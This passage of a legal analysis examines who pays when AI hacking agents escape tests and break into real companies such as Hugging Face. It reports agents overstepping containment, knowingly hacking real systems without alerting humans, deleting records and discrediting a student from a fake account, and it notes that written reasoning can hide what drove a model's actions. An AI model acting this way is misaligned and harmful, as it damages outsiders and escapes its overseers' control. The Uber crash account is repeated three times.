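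### What the company knew as a whole

If no single employee knew enough, a claimant might try to combine what several of them knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. A federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them. Without that rule, a company could escape liability by dividing the work so that no single employee knew enough.

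This theory fits OpenAI, because different staff saw the May and June warnings, and the leaders of the July response did not know about all of them. Put together, the warnings show that the company knew its agents could reach the internet through the package tool and could coordinate when they did.

Even the combined knowledge does not satisfy section 502, because someone could know that agents had reached the internet without knowing that they were inside somebody's computer without permission. The attack on RubyGems happened in May but became public only later, and a claimant would need to show that somebody at OpenAI knew about it at the time.

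It is also easier to combine employees' knowledge than their intent, because employees who each lack a plan do not have one collectively just because they work for the same company. Other courts have been sceptical of the *Bank of New England* approach, and in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government combine innocent employees' knowledge to show that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. Combining knowledge therefore gives a victim strong evidence that the company should have foreseen harm, but little evidence that it intended any.

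### What the agent intended

The third possibility is to find intent in the agent and attribute it to the company. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* points out that OpenAI's own announcement seems to describe most of the elements of a hacking offence, and that the models were plainly trying to get into Hugging Face. It cites a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that courts should understand intent by how a system functions, not by what it is like inside. But the article then asks whose intent counts, since OpenAI wanted to keep its models contained, and removing a car's brakes for a crash test is not a crime.

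On the functional approach, the evidence against OpenAI's agents is unusually good, because prosecutors rarely have a defendant's thoughts in writing. According to the complaint, one agent described the plan in its written reasoning as "clearly infrastructure hacking". The complaint also cites METR's report that some agents recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" and did not try to alert any human. If a human penetration tester had written those notes during a job, they would be strong evidence that he knew he had no permission.

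Anthropic's models are a harder case, because their prompts described a simulation. A model that believed its prompt would have thought it was allowed to access every target. A human with that belief would be innocent under the British Act, which requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised. American courts would probably reach the same result under the federal statute. The models ignored signs that the targets were real, but ignoring evidence is closer to recklessness than to knowledge.

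If liability depends on the agent's state of mind, a tester could protect itself by falsely telling every agent that nothing it sees is real. Under criminal law, a person who tricks an innocent helper into committing a crime is guilty of the crime himself. But that person must have the intent, and Anthropic's staff had made a mistake about the connection. When the model first got in, neither it nor anyone else in that episode clearly knew that it was breaking into a real company.

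Trespass to chattels would treat the two groups of agents alike, because both meant to enter the computers they entered and a mistake about permission is no excuse. A court willing to attribute the agents' intent to the tester could therefore hold Anthropic liable as readily as OpenAI, if the victim's computers suffered some harm.

Few courts have had to decide whose state of mind counts when software acts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that programs had made on a currency exchange at about 250 times the market price. The exchange had cancelled the trades and argued that the other side must have known they were a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. It reasoned that such programs have no mind of their own and only do what their programmers have told them to do. That reasoning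 would not work well for an agent that devises an attack its developers did not foresee.

A judge would also find it hard in practice to use the agent's intent. The hundreds of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did not all reason alike, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually led it to act. If companies learned that this reasoning could be used to convict them, they would have a reason to train models to write less of it, even though it is one of the main ways testers catch this behaviour.

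LASST's complaint alleges both that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's people caused the access, either knowingly or through wilful blindness. A court that followed *Amazon v. Perplexity* in treating an agent as a tool would disregard the first allegation and require proof of the second.

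## Which losses can be recovered

A company that an agent has broken into can win the argument about intent, or choose a claim that does not depend on it, and still recover very little. Courts readily compensate physical injury and property damage, but the 2026 intrusions mostly caused investigation costs, interrupted work, copied data and lost trust, which judges tend to treat as purely economic losses. The choice between negligence and strict liability may therefore matter less to a victim than how a judge classifies each loss.

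### What makes a loss purely economic

Financial loss is recoverable if it follows from damage to the claimant's own property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), an English case whose judgment judy.legal reproduces, contractors had carelessly cut the electricity cable to a steel factory. The factory claimed three sums:

- £368 for metal that was in the furnace when the power failed.
- £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal.
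- £1,767 for the profit on four more melts that it could not start until the power returned.

The Court of Appeal awarded the £368 and the £400 but not the £1,767 for the four missing melts. The same accident caused all three losses, but the loss of those four melts did not result from the damage to the metal.

Judges defend this rule mainly by pointing to how widely financial losses can spread. A collapsing crane injures the people beneath it, but can also close a street and cost every shop there a week's trade.

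### Two escapes from Pirbright

The English cases closest to an AI test concern a research site at Pirbright in Surrey, where scientists work on foot-and-mouth disease. Around the start of 1960, cattle nearby caught the disease, allegedly because a virus the laboratory had imported from Africa escaped. The government closed two local cattle markets, and the auctioneers who worked there sued for their lost profits.

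The auctioneers lost. According to The Dairy Site's *FMD outbreak in Surrey 50 years ago set legal precedent* (2007), Mr Justice Widgery ruled that the laboratory owed a duty of care only to people whose person or property the virus might foreseeably injure. Those people were cattle owners, and the auctioneers owned no cattle. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), he observed that an escape could "foreseeably affect almost all businesses in that area", including hauliers, dairies and sellers of cattle feed. The auctioneers' strict liability claim also failed. According to the headnote in Lloyd's Law Reports' *Weller & Co. v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965), the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* covers only the "proximate and direct consequences" of an escape.

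In 2007 the disease broke out around Pirbright again. Fourteen farmers blamed faulty drains and sued the research institute, a vaccine company that shared the site, and the government department that licensed both. Seven of the farmers had lost animals in the cull that followed the outbreak. Mr Justice Tugendhat (2009), in *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors*, records that the institute and the vaccine company paid these seven everything they claimed, without admitting liability. The two defendants had also offered to pay for the farmers' lost management time, which resembles the staff time lost to an intrusion.

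The other seven farmers' animals had stayed healthy, but the government had restricted the movement of livestock across Great Britain, so the farmers could not sell them at the right time. Tugendhat dismissed their claims without a trial. Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), a summary by barristers who acted for the institute, gives his reasons. He accepted that an animal which grows too fat or too thin while waiting to be sold might arguably be physically damaged, but he found this damage too indirect because the restrictions caused it, not the virus. He also refused to recognise a middle category of harm "analogous to physical damage", the category a hacked company would most want to rely on. He applied the same limits to nuisance and *Rylands*, so the farmers could not avoid them by suing on those grounds instead.

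Suppose an agent breaks into an online platform, and the platform advises all its users to change their passwords. Users whose accounts the agent never touched are in much the same position as the seven farmers with healthy animals, because their losses are real but come from a precaution.

### The gas leak

California's leading case arose from a leak that began in October 2015 at an underground gas storage site near Los Angeles. Before Southern California Gas stopped it four months later, about 100,000 tons of gas had escaped and some 15,000 people had moved out of the area. Local businesses, including a martial arts school and a day care, sued for the income they lost when their customers left. None of these businesses claimed any injury or property damage.

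In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Justice Cuéllar (2019), writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of California, rejected local businesses' claims for lost trade, even assuming the company had been careless. He found no sensible way to limit who could recover. The businesses proposed a five-mile limit, but he asked why a shop 4.9 miles from the leak should recover when one 5.1 miles away did not. Their losses also had no clear end, since they said trade would never fully return while the gas storage facility remained in use.

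Cuéllar also argued that if a company had to compensate every business that lost customers in an evacuation, it would have a motive to resist evacuations. The businesses can also insure against these losses more cheaply than the company can, because each knows roughly what it could lose, while the company's insurer would have to price losses to an unknown number of strangers. Cuéllar admitted that the rule produces some unfair results and called it "the least-worst rule out there".

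California's main exception covers people whom a transaction was meant to benefit. Courts have let a woman sue a notary who botched the will that left her the estate, and a restaurant sue its landlord's builder for finishing late. Legislatures have made other exceptions. After an oil spill, Californians who earn at least a quarter of their income from activities that use natural resources can recover lost profits without proving fault.

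In 1985, New Jersey's highest court went further and let an airline sue over a railway fire that had shut its terminal for twelve hours, because the airline belonged to an identifiable group that the railway had reason to know would suffer. Cuéllar noted that almost all other courts have declined to follow that decision.

None of the established exceptions covers the victim of an AI test. No transaction was meant to benefit Hugging Face, and no legislature has passed a law for escaped agents comparable to those for oil spills.

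### Whether an intrusion should be treated differently

Still, the worry about where liability should stop is weaker for an intrusion. A court could limit recovery to organisations whose computers the agent entered, and the developer's logs will usually show which ones it entered. A hacked company is also a direct target, unlike a day care that happened to be near a gas leak. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would draw the line in roughly the same place, because it would depend on whether the agent did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it.

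Cuéllar left room for this argument. In a footnote, he expressed no view on whether the same line-drawing problems arise in cyberspace, and cited a Pennsylvania case, *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Thieves had stolen employees' personal data from a hospital group and used it to file false tax returns. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania allowed the employees to sue their employer for negligence, although their losses were purely financial. But the employer had required them to hand over the data and then stored it badly. A developer whose agent attacks a stranger has no such relationship with the victim, so *Dittman* supports the argument less than a reader of the footnote might think.

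The insurance argument favours the tester, because a company can insure against intrusions into its own systems, while the tester's insurer cannot know whom an agent will attack. A trial judge in California would probably start from the general rule against recovery and expect the victim to justify an exception. On appeal, the victim would have a fair chance of recovering its direct costs but very little chance of recovering indirect losses.

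### Deleted and copied data

A victim could avoid the rule altogether if its data counted as property and the agent had damaged it. Courts disagree about whether even the complete loss of data is property damage. Many of the decisions interpret insurance policies that cover physical damage, so a judge in a tort case could depart from them. In one, a federal judge in Arizona decided in 2000 that computers which had lost their programming in a power cut were physically damaged, although nothing in them was broken. In another, the California Court of Appeal reached nearly the opposite result in 2003 about a database that crashed through human error, because the owner had lost nothing tangible.

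A victim can argue that deleting a file physically changes the disk. In 1991 the English Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage on that basis, though Parliament had by then moved most such cases into the Computer Misuse Act. The argument might help the company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted.

A claim for property damage does not help a company whose data an agent only copied, because the original is unchanged. The company may have to tighten its security, but the copying has not damaged its systems. Some American courts recognise a claim for wrongfully taking electronic records, as New York's highest court did in 2007, but the taking must be deliberate and the owner must usually have lost the use of the records. Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 allows courts to recognise new kinds of digital property, but it was written mainly for crypto-tokens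 and does not make copying a form of damage.

People whose personal details an agent has read are often in a worse position to recover compensation than the company that held the details. These people may have no financial loss to claim unless somebody misuses the information.

### Pricing one intrusion

Suppose an agent escapes from a hacking test in California and breaks into the systems of a company that runs online ordering for restaurants. It copies staff passwords and alters the software on forty servers so that they no longer start. The company takes its remaining servers offline as a precaution, and restaurants lose the service for three days. The table assumes that the victim has proved every part of its claim except that the law compensates the loss. The amounts are invented, and the ratings are estimates.

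| Loss | Amount | Negligence | Strict liability | Product liability | Enterprise liability for a deliberate intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic specialists | $300,000 | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Likely |
| Rebuilding the forty servers | $120,000 | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Refunds to restaurants | $180,000 | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Likely |
| Restaurants that later leave for a competitor | $400,000 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Doubtful |
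| One restaurant chain's lost sales | $250,000 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The negligence, strict liability and product liability columns are identical because all three rules depend on damage to property. The rating for the servers assumes that a judge would consider a machine damaged if it no longer starts, even though every part of it works. If the judge disagrees, the company has only pure economic losses and probably recovers nothing under any of the three rules.

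If the judge agrees, the company gets $120,000 and can argue for more, as the steel factory did with the profit on its ruined metal. Refunds for the time the damaged servers were down result from the damage. Refunds for the time the healthy servers were offline are more like the four missing melts. The developer would also object to any refund that the company's contracts did not require. The forensic work can be divided the same way. Some of it helped repair the servers, but the company would have had to find out which passwords the agent copied even if every server had kept running. A company that won both arguments outright would recover $600,000 of its own $1 million loss.

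The last column assumes that the court treats the agent as an employee and the break-in as a deliberate interference with the company's computers. Once the company proves some impairment, damages can include the financial losses that the interference caused, so the company would probably get the $600,000 without having to divide up the bill. If the court treated the agent as merely careless, the ratings would be the same as for negligence. A victim that can prove the required knowledge or intent can also recover investigation and repair costs under the hacking statutes.

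The restaurant chain cannot recover its losses under any of the rules. The agent never touched its computers, so it is in the same position as the auctioneers in *Weller*. Its best option is a claim under its contract with the ordering company, but that contract probably limits what it can claim.

In the European Union, the whole product liability column would read "unlikely", because the new directive compensates only human beings.

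### Victims who would rather not sue

A claim that might be worth $120,000 is hardly worth bringing, because the legal costs can exceed that. The seven Pirbright farmers who recovered all their losses put their legal costs at about £430,000. In England the loser also usually pays much of the winner's costs, which is a serious risk for a victim whose losses may not be recoverable.

When Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was asked on CNN on 31 July whether the company might sue, he said, "We don't want to" (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He said that a start-up of about 200 people did not necessarily have the legal resources, or the will to spend its time that way. He did not give up any claim, and the federal hacking statute allows two years to sue, so the company can change its mind until July 2028.

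The argument about resources is weaker now that Nvidia has a $13 billion deal to acquire Hugging Face, which Fortune (2026) reported in September. But OpenAI is a major customer for Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia has its own reasons not to sue.

Delangue had already asked OpenAI for something that no court would award. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he wanted the full records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences. When he made the request in late July, OpenAI had not publicly committed to either. A victim that negotiates is not bound by the rule on economic loss, and its bargaining power comes from publicity and the developer's wish to keep a business partner.

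Other victims may have further reasons not to sue. A lawsuit would let the developer's lawyers examine the victim's security and would reveal the breach to customers who may not know about it. Some victims will also depend on the developer's models. If an insurer has paid for the clean-up, it can usually take over the claim, so some of the first suits for damages may come from insurers.

### State attorneys general

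A state attorney general does not need to have suffered a loss to sue. Most can seek fines and court orders under consumer-protection statutes, and many can demand documents before they sue. The rule on pure economic loss does not limit fines, because a fine is not compensation.

In early August, fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the Hugging Face intrusion. In a letter quoted in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), they warned that OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. A preservation demand is not a formal accusation, but a company that destroys documents after receiving one can face serious penalties in a later case.

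Consumer-protection law does not easily cover a test with no customers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" the model, when OpenAI was testing it internally. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided this problem by suing over what OpenAI told people about its testing. His suit, filed on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law, accuses the company of misleading users and the public, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September and complains that it mostly sent back public information and redacted documents.

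The complaint describes much more harm than OpenAI's first disclosures did. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. Some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab faces.

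California also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares. A private victim can sue over a public nuisance only if its harm differs in kind from everyone else's, but the state does not have to show this. California courts have interpreted public nuisance broadly, and in 2017 an appeal court upheld an order requiring former lead paint manufacturers to pay to remove the paint from homes. OpenAI can reply that its agents interfered with the private rights of particular companies, not with any public right.

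The state wants an injunction, an order to end the harm, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine would depend on how the court counts violations. Counting eighty losses of control would give $200,000, while counting each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would give about $1.75 million. The fines would go to public funds, not to the organisations that the agents broke into. Similarly, after the gas leak, Southern California Gas agreed to pay $120 million in a settlement with local authorities, while the businesses that sued over their lost customers recovered nothing for those losses in negligence.

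## How responsibility is divided among developer, evaluator, host and victim

A victim who is legally entitled to compensation still has to decide whom to claim it from. In the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models did the damage, but another firm, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither had known the connection was open. Its promise to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" was about preventing a repeat and did not offer to pay for all the losses.

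OpenAI had the same problem with the same firm, Irregular. Willison's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an Irregular test in which a model exploited a real website whose domain happened to match the fictional target's name. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that there had been no sandbox escape or sophisticated cyber action, and said no issues remained open.

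Anthropic and Irregular could each blame the other with some justification, and a jury could find both careless. Irregular left the connection open and chose a fictional company that shared a real company's name. But the prompts for Anthropic's models did not specify which systems were in scope, and nobody noticed what the model was doing during roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work in each run. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

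### Splitting the loss

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect its whole award from any one of the liable defendants, who can then pursue the others for their shares. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim does not recover the share of a defendant who cannot pay. Comparative fault reduces the award by the victim's own share of the blame.

Suppose the restaurant-ordering company from the earlier example proves $600,000 of recoverable loss, and the jury finds the developer 50% at fault, the evaluator 30% and the company itself 20%.

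| Rule | Victim collects if the evaluator can pay | Victim collects if the evaluator is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Several liability | $480,000 | $300,000 |
| A bankrupt party's share falls on everyone else at fault | $480,000 | About $429,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

In the third row, the developer and the victim bear the evaluator's $180,000 in proportion to their own fault, so the victim loses two-sevenths of it. A handful of states still follow contributory negligence, which bars recovery by any victim who was at fault at all. Many other states bar recovery by a victim whose share of the fault reaches about half.

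In 1986, California's voters kept joint and several liability for economic damages, which cover any measurable financial loss, not just pure economic loss. But a careless victim may still have to bear part of what an insolvent defendant cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 California case in which an injured driver who was 20% at fault absorbed two-thirds of what an insolvent defendant owed.

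When several wrongdoers cause a single loss, English law also makes each of them liable for all of it, and a 1978 statute lets one who pays recover a fair contribution from the others. The European Union's new product liability directive makes defendants jointly liable too.

### The victim's own security

Developers can often argue that the victim was partly responsible. Anthropic's models got into systems through weak passwords and services that required no login, and one read credentials from a debug page that the owner had left exposed. The security company that ran Mythos 5's malicious package had apparently set its scanner to treat packages from PyPI as safe to install.

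A jury could count these as fault. Any reduction in damages would probably be modest, and a court that followed the Texas boar case would allow none. In Britain, a taskforce of lawyers and judges published a statement on AI liability in July 2026. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the taskforce sees no reason why a victim's carelessness cannot reduce an award for harm by AI, but it can never eliminate the award. Courts generally do not reduce awards for a victim's carelessness when the wrong was intentional.

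### Tests on the developer's own systems

When a developer runs its own test, responsibility is usually simple to divide. Bot Mutiny quotes the LASST complaint's argument that OpenAI is "both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm". OpenAI could ask a jury to assign some fault to JFrog. In California, that would mainly affect OpenAI and JFrog, because Hugging Face could still collect its financial losses from OpenAI.

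The hosts are more likely to be claimants than defendants. An online service that does not know an agent is misusing it will rarely be careless, and PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour. A host may also have a claim that other victims lack, for breach of its terms of service. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, thinks such a breach may be the most immediate basis for a legal claim in cases like AISI's, where GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its terms.

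That claim would avoid the rule on pure economic loss, since contract law routinely compensates financial loss. The tester might object that no person agreed to the terms. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which California has adopted, software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. It is unsettled whether that rule covers an agent that opened an account against its tester's wishes.

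### Contracted evaluators

In both American and English law, someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. If a plumber floods the flat below, the neighbour's claim is against the plumber, who decided how to do the work and could insure against mistakes. Meta, which blamed Irregular for the open connection, would rely on this rule.

The rule does not excuse the hirer's own carelessness in choosing, instructing or supervising the contractor. Anthropic used Irregular's environment but its own model and prompts, with its production safeguards off. It was arguably the operator of the test and not just a customer.

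Some duties also stay with the hirer even when a contractor does the work. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had overhauled them badly. The driver had not been careless, but the Supreme Court of California held her liable for the collision because she had a duty to keep her brakes in safe condition, whoever did the work. A developer that runs a hacking agent on a contractor's faulty network would be in a similar position if a court treated containing the agent as the same kind of duty.

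The peculiar risk doctrine is probably the most useful exception for victims. It makes a hirer liable, even if the hirer was careful, when the work carries a special danger that calls for special precautions and the contractor fails to take them. The same court explained in 1993 that the doctrine means innocent bystanders don't have to depend on a contractor's ability to pay.

The peculiar risk doctrine fits the Irregular tests better than ordinary strict liability does. Under Posner's reasoning, the fact that a routine check would have caught a mistake weighs against strict liability. Under the peculiar risk doctrine, a court assumes that precautions would have made the work safe and asks only whether the contractor took them. The doctrine's main weakness here is that its standard formulation covers physical harm, so a victim who lost only passwords and staff time would again struggle to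 recover. If a court instead found hacking tests abnormally dangerous, the developer would be strictly liable whether it ran the test or hired somebody to run it.

English law is less generous to victims. In 1934 the Court of Appeal held a company liable after photographers it had hired set fire to a cinema with their flash powder, but in 2008 the same court confined such liability to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. English law also recognises some duties that nobody can delegate. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the taskforce's examples: an employer's duty to its staff and a hospital's to its patients. A stranger harmed by a test has no such relationship with the tester.

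Contractors may become harder to distinguish from employees. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Courts mainly look at who controls how the work gets done, so access alone would not make METR's staff Anthropic's employees. If Anthropic respects METR's independence, it is less likely to be liable for METR's mistakes.

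### Government testers

By default, nobody can sue a government without its consent, a rule called sovereign immunity. The United States gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims over negligent or wrongful acts by federal employees if a private person would be liable for the same conduct.

In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), North Carolina residents sued over damage from sonic booms caused by military planes on a training mission. They could not show negligence, so they relied on strict liability for dangerous activities. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the Federal Tort Claims Act requires a negligent or wrongful act, and causing damage without fault is neither. The ruling confirmed what the California Court of Appeal had assumed in the Lockheed case. Under it, a federal agency that tested a hacking agent would not be strictly liable for the damage.

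A victim who can prove negligence must also overcome the discretionary-function exception, which protects officials' policy choices, even bad ones. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a baby who caught polio from a vaccine. A judge first asks whether a rule dictated what the official had to do. If not, the judge asks whether the official's choice was the kind that involves weighing public policy. The family's claim could proceed because they alleged that regulators had skipped a mandatory step.

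An American agency that had run AISI's July exercise would probably be immune, because it had weighed realism against safety. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it tests models under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It has since admitted that it did not revisit its judgement about the risk quickly enough as models improved, but an American agency could probably admit the same and keep its immunity. It would not be immune if a binding rule had required staff to restrict the connection. AISI's own sandboxing guidelines only recommend tailoring the sandbox to the evaluation, which leaves staff a choice.

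The exception can protect an agency that left the internet connection open on purpose, but an agency whose staff forgot to close it would be easier to sue, because forgetting is not a policy decision. The Act does not cover the government's contractors, so if a federal agency had hired Irregular, the victim would normally have to sue Irregular.

The United Kingdom has consented more broadly to being sued. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for its employees' torts much as a private employer would be, with no general exception for discretionary choices. British judges hesitate to second-guess policy, but the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that public bodies generally owe the same duty as anyone else not to injure people by their own actions. AISI belongs to a government department, so a victim with a recoverable loss could sue in England over the July exercise.

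An American victim would struggle to sue AISI in American courts. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, as one target of AISI's agent. He warned the project's maintainer that the proposed code was malicious, and the agent tried to discredit him from a fake account. Foreign states are generally immune in American courts. An exception covers torts that injure people or property in the United States, but in 2017 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a claim by a Maryland man who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong had happened abroad. AISI ran its agents from its own research systems, so a claim by Demir would probably fail for the same reason.

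Immunity gives victims a reason to seek compensation from the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI, as a trusted partner, switch off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. A developer can reply that it had no say in AISI's network settings. That argument was good in July, but it is weaker now that AISI has published what its settings led to.

### Independent researchers

A researcher who buys ordinary access and runs a test at home is both the evaluator and the user. He is liable for his own carelessness, though he may have little money to pay damages. The nearest real example, reported by Axios, was not a research test. An Australian asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer.

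The developer is less involved here than in any other arrangement. It did not write the task, and its terms of use usually forbid attacks on other people's systems. But it distributed the model, so it could face product liability, and the safeguards it released should have been on. If a model with those safeguards still breaks into a stranger's computer during a harmless exercise, a court will probably assign the developer a larger share of responsibility than the researcher.

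Some developers promise not to sue researchers who test their products in good faith. These promises bind only the developer, so a hospital could still sue a researcher whose agent strays into its network.

### Indemnity and insurance

According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, contracts will probably remain the main way to allocate risk in AI supply chains. A developer and its evaluator can settle almost everything between themselves by contract, including through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's loss. If the evaluator's contract caps its liability at $100,000, a developer that paid the whole $480,000 in the earlier example might recover only $100,000 instead of the $180,000 that matches the evaluator's share of the fault.

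An indemnity between the developer, evaluator or host doesn't take away the victim's claim, because the parties can't sign away the rights of someone who didn't agree to it. It usually doesn't give the victim a new claim either. The victim sues whoever wronged it, and the indemnity determines who bears the cost afterwards.

An indemnity is also limited by what the company giving it can pay. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. That would comfortably cover the losses disclosed so far, but not those from a package that spread through software worldwide. In *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the law firm A&O Shearman worries about application builders in a "squeezed middle", who face claims they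 cannot pass up to the model's developer. A small testing firm could have the same difficulty.

Insurance helps the victim more directly, because it can pay damages that the defendant could not. But liability insurance pays only what the insured legally owes, so if a court treats the victim's costs as pure economic loss, the insurer owes nothing. Standard American general liability policies also exclude electronic data from property damage, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts their wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*), and that uncertainty is unlikely to lower premiums.

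California requires companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages before they test driverless cars on public roads.

### What happened after road tests went wrong

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on a safety driver to step in. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone.

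In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal accident investigators named the inattention of the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, so no court divided the civil responsibility.

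After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, while Uber settled with the victim's family. A hacking test may have nobody in a comparable role, since agents can work for a day without supervision. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI would be the staff on call on 27 June. They had less warning than Vasquez of what could follow, and other people had designed the test, so prosecuting them would do little good.

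*Nilsson v. General Motors* (2018) came closer to answering the civil question. A self-driving Chevrolet being tested in San Francisco with a backup driver abandoned a lane change and collided with Oscar Nilsson's motorcycle. Nilsson claimed that the car itself had driven negligently. In its answer to the complaint, General Motors accepted that the car had to use reasonable care but denied that it had failed to do so. Police blamed Nilsson in their report for overtaking too soon. The parties settled that year without a ruling.

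The case is therefore a precedent only in the loose sense, but it shows that a company may prefer to defend its machine's conduct as if a human had been driving rather than let a jury examine its engineering. That defence would be unattractive to a developer whose agent has spent days inside someone's servers.

### Where jurors put the machine's share

When people blame an AI, a court has to assign that blame to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases of accidental harm, such as a leaked manuscript or lost business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that had deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

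Just over a third of participants (36%) blamed the AI in at least one case. Three of them gave the same first answer and then moved the AI's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

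On a $1 million loss, the third participant's change of mind would cost the victim $150,000.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of its fault to the victim, the user or both. That figure includes people like the second participant, who only raised everyone else's share in proportion, as American courts often do with a bankrupt defendant's share. Without them, the figure is 26 of 95 (27%), and the victim's share rose in 13 of those. The lower figure seems the better measure of how far jurors let the company off.

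The study's participants worked alone, without lawyers or other jurors, and the cases involved ordinary users of a released product. In a hacking test, the "user" is the developer or its evaluator, so blame shifted to the user would still fall on the people running the test. The study's victims had also contributed more to their own harm than most victims of a test. In the data-loss case, for instance, the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups.

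In the last round, participants saw how their fault percentages would translate into money. Some learned of rules with thresholds, under which a small change in fault could decide whether the victim got anything. Only 10 of 258 answers in that group crossed a threshold, against 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, because jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a rich defendant pay.

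Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes technology-specific rules in general, arguing that the common law adapts better than hastily written statutes. The proposal would change little for a test victim in California, which already applies joint and several liability to financial losses. It also would not help in the 23 answers where the AI's fault moved to the victim alone, because joint and several liability protects victims from defendants who cannot pay, not from jurors who blame the victim.

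## How each rule changes the incentive to test and to disclose

A developer that expects to pay damages for its agents' intrusions may isolate its tests better, but it may also run fewer tests or avoid looking closely at what the agents did. Those reactions affect people who will never sue, because the public relies on developers to find out what their models can do.

### How often to test

The standard economic comparison is *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), which finds that both rules lead to the same level of care if courts can tell what reasonable care is. In the earlier negligence example, a developer would buy the $200,000 containment audit under either rule, because skipping it would make the developer liable under negligence and buying it would reduce expected payments by $900,000 under strict liability.

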